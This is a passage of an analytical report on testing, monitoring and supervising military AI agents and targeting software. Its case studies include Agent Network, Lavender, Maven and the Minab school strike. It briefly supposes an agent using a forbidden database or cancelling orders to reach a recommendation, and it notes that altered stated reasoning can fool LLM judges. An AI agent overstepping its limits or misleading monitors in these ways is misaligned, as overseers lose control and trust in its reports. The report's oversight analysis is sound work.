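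Memory makes the trials dependent on each other. An agent that remembers the first trial may do better in the second because it has seen the answer, or worse because it has drawn a wrong conclusion. Richard and colleagues recommend starting every trial with the same model version, configuration, tools and memory. This makes independent trials possible, but the results apply only to an agent with that memory. Testers could repeat the series with an empty memory, a month's worth and six months' worth, which would take 177 trials instead of 59. They could run that many overnight in software, but not with a crew.

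### Evidence that goes out of date without a declared change

A test result is normally treated as valid until someone declares a change to the system, such as a new software version. But an agent's memory can make the result obsolete even if no version number changes.

In the study's naval scenario, the software passes its picture of the sea from one watch to the next, including its own conclusions, which it doesn't distinguish from sensor observations. An officer coming on duty might see a ship marked as hostile and not know that the software had inferred this without any sensor identifying the ship. The records still show the configuration that testers approved, so nothing prompts a new test.

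The same could happen with the four aircraft if their software had a memory. Suppose an operator stops several strikes on white lorries because a market is open that week, and the software learns to rule out all white lorries as targets. A month later, it doesn't propose strikes even on those carrying rockets. A few approvals could also have the opposite effect, leading it to treat every white lorry as a target. In either case, the error rates that the lawyers relied on would no longer be accurate.

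Freezing the memory would keep the evidence valid, but it would also remove what officers wanted, a picture that carries over from one watch to the next. Correcting the memory is hard because an officer may delete a wrong conclusion after other agents have copied it, put it in summaries or acted on it. Richard and colleagues report that some agents keep both the old and the corrected memories and cannot determine which is valid. A tester should therefore plant a false report, correct it an hour later, and measure how long the error continues to affect the agent's recommendations.

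### Whether an operator can still supervise

Testers often treat the operator as a safeguard, but she can be one only if she has the knowledge, authority and time to intervene. Her training gradually goes out of date as an agent's behaviour changes, and delegation gives her more agents to keep track of.

Richard and colleagues cite earlier research that found more automation usually improves routine performance and often reduces workload, but leaves people less aware of the situation and worse at recovering when the automation fails. In studies of remote supervision, the time available was one of the strongest predictors of whether people took over successfully, and often mattered more than their experience.

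Richard and colleagues describe an officer who approves the transfer of units between tasks. The number of proposals she receives depends on the software, not on how many officers are available. Suppose she can check 20 an hour, at three minutes each, and the software makes 12 an hour on a quiet day and 60 in a battle. She can check them all on the quiet day but at most a third in the battle. If she approves the rest anyway, her control over them is nominal. Because approvals rise both when the software improves and when officers stop checking, Richard and colleagues want forces to record how often officers reject a proposal and why.

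They identify this problem but don't assess methods for solving it, for two reasons. First, supervision depends on the operator and the system together, so the evidence has to come from experiments with people, which their collection of testing practices didn't cover. Second, testers need to know how well a system performs to judge whether an operator relies on it too much, and methods for measuring an agent's changing performance are still immature. They call supervision the largest gap in their analysis.

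The first reason is a limit of the study, since methods such as frozen simulations, prediction tests and time margins already exist. The second is a real obstacle, but testers can partly overcome it by saving copies of the agent at different ages. They could run a copy saved when the agent was new and another saved at six months in a simulator, and test how well the same crews predict each one's behaviour. If the crews are right in 9 of 10 cases with the new agent but only 6 of 10 with the older one, the crews need retraining, even if the older agent makes better recommendations.

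### Narrower claims

Richard and colleagues conclude that published methods can't support a broad claim about how a whole agent system will behave. They think narrower claims are possible once the methods mature.

A project can limit the claim to a particular mission. Developers of self-driving cars specify the roads, weather and speeds a car should handle, then test a sample of situations within those limits. Developers of the software that moves units might likewise specify that it should recommend only transfers of supply and maintenance units within one division over the next 24 hours. Testers would then know what they had to cover. But military limits are harder to specify than those for a car, because an enemy will look for situations outside them.

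Testers can also judge the whole sequence of an agent's actions. An agent may reach a good recommendation after using a forbidden database or cancelling an order it should have left alone. Testing only the final answer would miss this. People can't read thousands of these sequences, so developers often have another language model mark them. In the first benchmark to compare such automated judges' marks with experts' marks, no judge did well on every type of task. Other researchers found that rewording the marking instructions could change the verdict, and that altering an agent's stated reasoning, but not its actions, could raise the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. Richard and colleagues therefore consider these judges better suited to finding cases for further study than to certifying a system.

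A project can enforce limits while the system runs by using a separate program to check each action just before the agent carries it out and block any action that breaks a rule. In the first scenario in the table, the rule might be that no unit protecting an attack can move in the two hours before the attack without the commander's approval. That would stop the dangerous transfer even if no tester had thought of it. Engineers can test the checker far more thoroughly than the agent because the checker only applies a fixed set of rules. However, "follow the commander's intent" is too vague to be one of those rules.

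Finally, testers can claim that variation between runs stays within a stated range. They also have to check that the recommendations are good, because an agent could recommend the same bad move 20 times in a row.

Enforced limits contribute most to human control, because a commander can set them in advance and they work when nobody is watching. The other claims mainly help her judge how much to rely on the agent.

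### Expiry dates and retesting in theatre

Even a narrow claim can go out of date. Richard and colleagues propose setting conditions under which evidence expires and making someone responsible for the uncertainty that remains. Officials would then have to keep renewing the decision to field a system.

A project could use its own test data to calculate an expiry date for its test results. Suppose an agent's recommendations are wrong 2 per cent of the time, the commander will accept an error rate of up to 5 per cent, and experience with similar agents suggests that the rate could rise by half a percentage point a month. The results would then expire after six months. If the trials were small and the true rate could already be 3.5 per cent, they would expire after three months. Some events should make the results expire sooner, such as a new data source, a new ally on the network or a move to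 a different kind of terrain.

If the date passes during an operation, few commanders will want to switch the agent off. The project should therefore decide beforehand what the agent may still do. For example, the unit could restore the memory that testers approved or restrict the agent to low-risk recommendations until someone retests it.

Monitoring can reveal problems before the test evidence expires. Richard and colleagues describe one method, which is to keep a frozen twin, a copy of the agent exactly as testers approved it, and give it a sample of the real agent's work. If the two disagree on 4 per cent of cases in the first month and 15 per cent in the third, the real agent has changed. The comparison doesn't show which is right, since the real agent may have learned something useful. It also can't detect changes in the world, because a new type of decoy could fool both.

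Whether an alarm goes off also depends on its baseline. Suppose the error rate grows by 10 per cent of its current value every month. An alarm that compares each month with the one before, and goes off at a rise of 20 per cent, would never sound, although the rate would more than triple in a year. An alarm with the same threshold that compares each month with the original tests would go off in the second month. For this reason, Richard and colleagues recommend pairing moving baselines with a fixed one.

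To find out whether the world has changed, a unit needs recent cases from its own area of operations for which it has since learned the correct answers. With 60 of these, it would probably notice an error rate rising from 2 to 20 per cent, because it would expect about 12 mistakes instead of one, but it probably wouldn't notice a rise to 4 per cent. Drawing on practice in aviation and nuclear power, Richard and colleagues suggest that a measured change in behaviour should trigger a new approval process, but they say nobody yet knows how large the change should be.

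The pace of war makes this difficult. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026) reports that US Transportation Command built about 33 AI tools in the first two weeks of its operations in the 2026 war with Iran. The report relays an official's interview with DefenseScoop. Specialists had to produce a working version within 24 hours and then improve it using operators' comments. About half the tools were still in use months later. The account doesn't describe how anyone tested them, and no second outlet has confirmed the number.

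The tools it describes did jobs such as summarising diplomatic cables and filling gaps in fuel data. A two-week permit after a quick check would be reasonable for that kind of work, and the command could then test the tools it wanted to keep. A tool that proposed targets would need far more testing before its first use.

US Army Cyber Command comes closer to continuous monitoring. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October 2026 that people check the work of its AI agents daily, retrain them if necessary and decide which tasks they can do alone. For now, a human remains in the loop for all of the work, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). Expanding an agent's freedom in small steps is sensible, but each retraining makes some earlier evidence out of date. Eubank didn't say what results an agent needs before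 it can work alone, or whether anyone measures how well people check its work.

### Monitoring the operators too

A human-machine team can get worse because the people in it have changed. If half of a unit's operators rotate out every six months, half of the operators whose skills were measured in the trials will be gone after one rotation, without any change in the software records. Boardman and McNeish's ways to maintain human control include reviewing training and having a way to report when people have lost control. Such reports help only if operators realise they have lost control, so a unit also needs measurements.

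The obvious measure, the share of proposals that operators reject, can stay almost the same while performance collapses. In this invented example, the software gets worse as the operators become less careful:

| Per 100 proposals | At fielding | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 10 | 20 |
| Wrong proposals rejected | 7 | 8 |
| Right proposals rejected | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| Total rejected | 11.5 | 11.2 |
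| Wrong proposals approved | 3 | 12 |

A commander who looked only at the total would conclude that nothing had changed, although four times as many wrong proposals now get through. To detect the increase, the unit has to have someone with more time recheck a random sample of approved proposals. Out of 100, that person would find about 3 wrong ones at fielding and about 14 six months later.

Those checks would reveal the problem but not its cause. To find the cause, the unit would also need the logs and simulator sessions described earlier. For agents, the logs also have to record which version the operator was using and what was in its memory. The simulator sessions have to use the agent's current memory, because operators who can still spot the original version's errors may miss new kinds.

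All this takes people away from other work. If a second check takes ten minutes, 100 of them take nearly 17 hours, or about two working days. A headquarters could do that once a month for software that proposes strikes, but not for every agent that drafts a memo.

### Agent Network

On 25 June 2026, the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". The Pentagon's AI office leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. Agent Network builds on work by the AI company Lumbra and by Palantir. Palantir's technology underpins the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main software for combining battlefield data and identifying targets. In September, Harper reported that more than 100,000 personnel use Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use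 Maven Smart System*).

The Department of War (the name the Pentagon now uses) promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. It adds that Agent Network does not autonomously select or strike targets and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. The AI office's website, ai.mil, says the project covers everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The two descriptions are compatible if agents carry out some steps and people make the decisions between them. But neither specifies which steps the agents carry out, so outsiders can't tell how many decisions a commander would have to make or how quickly.

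According to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*, the project's first uses include predictive targeting, and its aim is a common network of agents supervised by people. The project therefore depends on at least two assumptions that Richard and colleagues say agents weaken: that a group of agents will behave as tests of each one suggest, and that people can supervise them.

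No test plan, pass mark or result for Agent Network appears to have become public since the announcement. Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network* (2026) reports that each of the Pentagon's priority AI projects has one accountable leader and that two senior officials review results every month. It also quotes a deputy AI chief who in April praised a test team for "working tirelessly" on how to evaluate the safety and reliability of work that uses AI. That praise came two months before the announcement and suggests that the team was still developing its methods.

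The system may have been tested even though no results have been published, since the Pentagon would probably classify results for targeting software. But an intelligence security official in the department who doesn't work on the programme said that tracking the performance of every agent across the department is a major challenge, according to Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026).

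Personnel created more than 100,000 agents in five weeks with a separate Google tool, according to an unnamed Pentagon source whose figure Potomac Officers Club repeats. Most of these agents probably do minor office jobs, and many may never be used again. Checking each one for an hour a month would still take about 600 full-time staff. The department can realistically monitor only the agents that could contribute to serious harm, so it first has to identify them.

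The Pentagon is also trying to approve software faster. Cameron Stanley, its AI chief, said approvals to run software on military networks can take up to 18 months and are under review, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026). An agent could change many times in 18 months, so a faster approval might well be based on more accurate evidence. The approval would be safer still if it lasted only a few months and officials had to renew it.

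Agent Network's monthly reviews would be a good time to do this. The accountable leader could report how much the agents differed from the tested version, how many of the options that commanders had approved were found wrong in a second check, and which evidence was about to expire. The two officials could then renew, restrict or withdraw each permitted use. Even if the figures stayed secret, the Pentagon could publish how often it retests the agents, whether commanders and their staffs take part, and who can suspend a use when its evidence expires.

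## Whether human approval is real in operations

The Pentagon has promised that commanders will make every decision in Agent Network, and it has made the same promise about the war with Iran. "We follow the law and humans make decisions," Hegseth told senators in spring 2026, according to Lyngaas (2026) in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. A log entry can show that someone approved a target, but a unit needs evidence that they would have refused a wrong proposal to show that they exercised judgment. Without that evidence, their control may be only nominal.

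The two rates used earlier, *c* (the share of wrong proposals she rejects) and *o* (the share of sound proposals she rejects), can show whether she is using judgment. If she is, *c* is well above *o*. If the two are equal, her approval carries no information about the target, however long she takes over it. But units at war rarely find out quickly which proposals were wrong, so they have to look for signs of judgment in their logs.

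### Four measures from the logs

The simplest measure is time per decision, from when the reviewer opens a proposal to when she approves or rejects it. Very short times are strong evidence against real review. If careful operators in a simulator need at least 40 seconds to look through the evidence, someone who approves after 8 seconds hasn't looked through it, though a colleague may have done so earlier. Long times are much weaker evidence of real review, because the reviewer may have left the proposal open while she took a phone call, and a unit ordered to raise its average can wait before clicking. The share of decisions faster than the shortest possible check is therefore more useful than the average.

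The share of proposals rejected is even harder to interpret. A low rate may mean good proposals or inattentive review. In the earlier example of software that got worse, the rate barely changed while reviewers approved four times as many wrong proposals. A reviewer could also meet any rejection quota by rejecting proposals at random.

This measure becomes useful once someone outside the unit has estimated what share of proposals are wrong. Reviewers can't catch more wrong proposals than they reject, so *c* can be no higher than the share of proposals rejected divided by the share that are wrong. If an independent sample finds that 10 per cent are wrong and reviewers reject only 2 per cent, they catch at most one in five of the wrong proposals.

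A third measure is the share of proposals that reviewers check against a second source. Software can record that someone opened a file but not that she read it, and a reviewer who knows about the measure can open every file without reading them. The second source may also repeat the first. Two intelligence reports that rest on the same ten-year-old photograph will agree, so the log has to record where each piece of evidence came from and how old it is.

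The most direct measure is the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. Airports use similar tests, in which software inserts fake images of weapons into X-rays of luggage and records whether screeners notice. A targeting unit could insert false proposals, with a lock to stop them from reaching a weapon. This would also produce far more data than most trials. If 20 reviewers each see 50 proposals a day and one in 100 is false, the unit gets 10 tests a day, or 300 a month.

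Tests with planted errors can overstate how well reviewers catch real ones. Planted errors may be easier to spot, and a commander who wants a good score can choose obvious ones or warn the crew. Reviewers can also raise their score by rejecting anything doubtful, so the unit has to count the sound proposals they reject. Someone outside the unit should design the false proposals, preferably from past mistakes. Some commanders will reasonably refuse to put false targets into a live system during a battle, but they could run the test in exercises at the pace of battle instead.

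### Lavender

The best-known allegation of nominal review concerns Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in Gaza after October 2023. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. They said that Lavender rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants and, at its peak, marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. They also said that a check of several hundred names had found the software right about 90 per cent of the time. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target and approving dozens a day. The officers said that the main check for suspected junior militants was that the target was a man.

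The Israeli military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and didn't list people approved for attack. It denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It also said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently.

The military and the officers disagree about what the software did. Their accounts of human review could both be accurate, though, because the military described its rules and the officers described what they say people did. Logged review times would do much to settle the question, but neither side has published any. The officers' accounts are specific and come from people who say they did the work, but outsiders can't verify them.

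If the figure of 20 seconds per name is right, one person could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks. At half an hour each, the list would have taken 50 people about nine weeks. Not everyone on the list came up for attack, so the real task was smaller. A more careful review was therefore possible with enough staff and a slower campaign.

What a reviewer checks matters more than how long the check takes. Checking that a target is male catches a mistake only when the software has marked a woman. If nearly everyone it marks is a man, this check catches almost no mistakes, even if the reviewer spends ten minutes on it. If about 10 per cent of the names Lavender marked were wrong, reviewers who were catching the mistakes would have rejected about 10 per cent of them, but no rejection rate for Lavender appears to be public.

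### Maven in the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System is in use in every US combatant command and in operations against Iran, the reporter Katrina Manson told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets with its help in the first 24 hours of the war, and 13,000 within a month. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, has confirmed that his staff use AI tools to "sift through vast amounts of data in seconds", according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth*.

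A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but that isn't how long anyone spent on a decision, because many people work in parallel and planners had prepared many of the targets before the war began. About 18 people working 12 hours a day for the month could have given each of the 13,000 targets half an hour of review. The number of strikes alone therefore doesn't show that review was nominal.

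Reports about staffing and preparation are more worrying. In earlier conflicts, staff could spend hours preparing a list of proposed targets, including checking that each one suited the operation's aims. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* cites people familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry who said that, before the attack on Iran, Maven helped staff do much of this work in minutes.

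*Провал разведки и технологий*, from the Ukrainian outlet Focus, reports that the Pentagon had meanwhile cut its civilian harm reduction teams by about 90 per cent, and that Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Working the same hours, ten people could have spent about 17 minutes on each of the 13,000 targets, and one person less than two. The team was probably never meant to examine every target, but one person could not have properly examined even a large share of them.

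### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Other counts differ, and Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children died.

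The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. Satellite images from 2017 show walls and entrances separating the school from the compound, and images from 2018 show a football pitch and children's play markings, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. In 2019 an American analyst noted the changes in an intelligence tool that wasn't linked to the official database for developing targets. Analysts reviewed the building several more times in later years, but nobody updated the database, according to people familiar with the inquiry cited in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026).

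The Pentagon hasn't released its report on the strike, so the claims about AI's part in it have very different degrees of support.

| Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| US forces used AI tools to process intelligence during the campaign | Confirmed | Cooper's public statement |
| American missiles hit the school | Well supported, though the US had not publicly accepted responsibility by September | Missile fragments; officials involved in the inquiry |
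| The targeting database still listed the site as military | Reported | Unnamed officials; satellite images confirm that the site had changed |
| Some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven to flag old or conflicting intelligence | Alleged | Unnamed officials involved in the inquiry |
| Maven malfunctioned, or chose the school by itself | No public evidence | Palantir denies that its software was at fault |
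| Maven proposed the school or moved it up the list | Unknown | |
| Someone checked before the strike that the record was up to date | Unknown | |

Many outlets have carried the allegation of overreliance, but most of them repeat a single Bloomberg report, so they don't confirm each other. The September Los Angeles Times article appears to be that report. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which drew on the Bloomberg report and others, concluded that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack the school.

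Palantir says it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The company has an obvious interest in this account, but it fits what the officials described. An old database entry could have misled planners without any AI. If the officials are right, Maven contributed indirectly, because it helped to shorten the time for checking and some staff took the lack of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound. That would be the kind of automation bias in which people fail to act because the system gave no alert.

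Some log measures, such as a count of reviews, could have looked reassuring for this target because the building had been through several reviews. A record of the age and origin of the evidence might have revealed the problem, as might a test in which someone planted outdated records and counted how many the staff noticed.

Palantir has since added tools to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. One person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. The tools could prevent another Minab if they can access the newer information. They could also make reviewers less careful, and the military won't know which effect is larger unless it tests reviewers with and without the tools.

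### The September hearing

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses said human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The notice for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists the loss of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions among its concerns.

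The commission, which can't pass legislation, heard five witnesses from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university. None spoke for the Pentagon or a supplier, so nobody was there to answer for how reviewers work or provide figures. The hearing is therefore better evidence of critics' concerns than of what happens in a targeting cell.

One of the witnesses, Steven Feldstein, is a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He later told O'Connor that militaries use targeting systems mainly to generate as many potentially valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. That would explain why reviewers come under pressure even if every tool works as designed, since leaders who measure success by the number of targets struck would see each rejection as a loss.

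In March more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth whether the military had used Maven to identify the school and, if so, whether a human had verified the target. *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) reports that a week after the hearing, Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it, and that this may have led to faulty operations.

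The Pentagon plans to update its policy on autonomous weapons, but that policy doesn't cover targeting software like Maven unless it is part of a weapon. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, told senators in May that lessons from Iran were one reason for the update, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*.

### Who carries the blame

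If approval is nominal, the approver may become what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", blamed for an outcome she had little power over. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the operators were heavily blamed although poorly designed controls had given them confusing information.

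Suppose an officer approved the strike on the school after spending a few minutes on a record that looked current, and had no access to the analyst's remark. She could have asked for a newer image, so she would bear some blame. But other people had much more power to prevent the strike, including those who left the two systems unconnected, cut the civilian harm team and demanded more than 1,000 targets in a day. If an inquiry blamed only the officer, her replacement could make the same mistake.

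No public account shows this happening with the Minab strike, and nobody has publicly taken the blame for it. Palantir disclaims responsibility for the data, and President Trump has said it may never be possible to determine fault. UN investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, but attributed it to the United States and not to an individual officer.

The law makes commanders responsible for their targeting decisions, and an officer who knows she will have to answer for a strike may check it more carefully, provided she is able to check it. Commanders also set the pace and the number of reviewers, and a military can hold them responsible for those decisions without excusing the officer who approves the strike. The usual objection is that spreading responsibility lets everyone escape it, so the military has to record who made each decision. A record that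 the approver had 60 proposals waiting and no recent image may also protect her from blame, which is easy to assign when the log contains only her name.

### Mistakes without AI

People also misidentify targets without AI, sometimes when they have plenty of time and information. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that it had been his decision and his responsibility.

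In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Just Security's *Questions to Investigate U.S. Drone Strike in Kabul* recounts that Central Command first said it was "confident" of having hit its target and had no indication of civilian casualties. The Pentagon later admitted that the strike was a mistake. Operators had watched the car for about eight hours, so the strike would have scored very well on a measure of time per decision.

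These cases show that an unaided person cannot be relied on to prevent errors, and that software might sometimes help. Ramos thinks AI that combined his sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome. He still opposes letting machines make lethal decisions in close ground combat, because he thinks they cannot judge intent among civilians and rubble. He bases his argument on experience and his view of what AI is, and does not compare error rates.

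The debate lacks such a comparison. Minab and the two terrible mistakes made without AI are too few cases to show how often people err with or without Maven. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation published by the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early military AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia and reports that harm increased when the AI arrived. The number and type of strikes may also have changed, so the AI may not have caused the increase, but these findings are a reason to doubt claims that AI has already made targeting safer.

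Even if AI lowered the error rate, real review would still be worthwhile because the remaining errors can spread more widely. Ramos's mistake affected one engagement, whereas a wrong entry in a shared database reaches everyone who plans from it, and they will all appear to agree.

### What the AutoPractices toolkit recommends

*Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit from the AutoPractices Project at the University of Southern Denmark, gives the most detailed public advice on keeping people's decisions real. Bode led the project, and 49 specialists from military, legal, technical and other fields contributed through surveys, interviews and workshops. The toolkit defines human agency as the capacity to understand and reasonably foresee what a system will do, to decide on suitable action in time, and to act in a way that can affect the system's use. This is close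 to the NATO group's definition of human control. In an earlier paper from the project, *Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up* (2025), Nadibaidze warned against reducing human decisions to "a veto or nominal approval".

For operations, the toolkit recommends that forces log the targeting process and keep stricter records for riskier systems. It also recommends an equivalent of an aircraft's black box to record malfunctions and accidents. This record could describe what happened from the point of view of the people involved and need not include technical data. Commanders should be able to slow a system down, override it or switch it off, and they can have several operators review a decision. Designers should show reviewers the data points that led the software to identify a target.

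Much of the work of making human approval real has to happen before the fighting starts. The toolkit recommends that political and strategic leaders set limits on a system's use and decide which risks they accept before anyone builds it. It also warns that commanders may have less control than they think because earlier decisions have narrowed their choices. At Central Command, for example, the team was down to one person, and no reviewer could restore the other nine posts during the first night of the war.

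Having several operators review a target helps only if they can make different mistakes. If two reviewers each independently catch half of the wrong proposals, together they catch 75 per cent. If both rely on the same outdated record, they catch half at best, and perhaps none in a case like Minab.

The toolkit's practices reflect participants' experience, and the project didn't test whether they work. The toolkit calls for precise metrics and warns against box-ticking, but it gives no figures, so a force could follow every heading and still allow only 20 seconds per target.

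### What outsiders would need to see

Most of the toolkit's records are for the force itself and its developers, but an outsider who wants to check a claim about human judgment also needs some of the results.

| What the force records | What it could publish later | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Origin and date of the evidence for each target | Share of approved targets with no confirmation from the past year | Whether reviewers relied on old intelligence |
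| When the reviewer opened the proposal, what she looked at and how many others were waiting | Share of approvals faster than the shortest possible check | Whether she had time to exercise judgment |
| Each rejection and the reason for it | Share rejected at each stage of review | Whether anyone ever says no |
| Planted errors and reviewers' responses | Share caught, share of sound proposals rejected, number of tests and who designed them | Whether decisions depend on the evidence |
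| What investigators found after each strike | Number of strikes investigated and number found mistaken | How often the whole process fails |

The force would have to publish the rejection rate, the score on planted errors and the number of strikes investigated together. A low rejection rate suggests good proposals if reviewers catch most planted errors, but inattentive review if they miss most of them. The number of strikes investigated matters because a force that investigates none will find no mistakes.

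As with assurance cases, some secrecy is justified, but an enemy would learn little from totals published six months late, and inspectors with security clearance could see current figures. The inspectors should choose which approvals to examine, and the force should keep a copy of the logs where the unit can't alter it. If one approval in 20 was based on outdated evidence, a random sample of 59 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such approval.

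The most important records for Minab are those for a single target. The Pentagon could release the age of the newest image available to the people who approved the strike, the time they spent on the target, and whether Maven had proposed it or only displayed it. It could do this without naming anyone or revealing how it collects intelligence. The House Democrats asked whether a human had verified the target, but they could not learn from a bare "yes" whether that person had any chance of discovering that it was a school.
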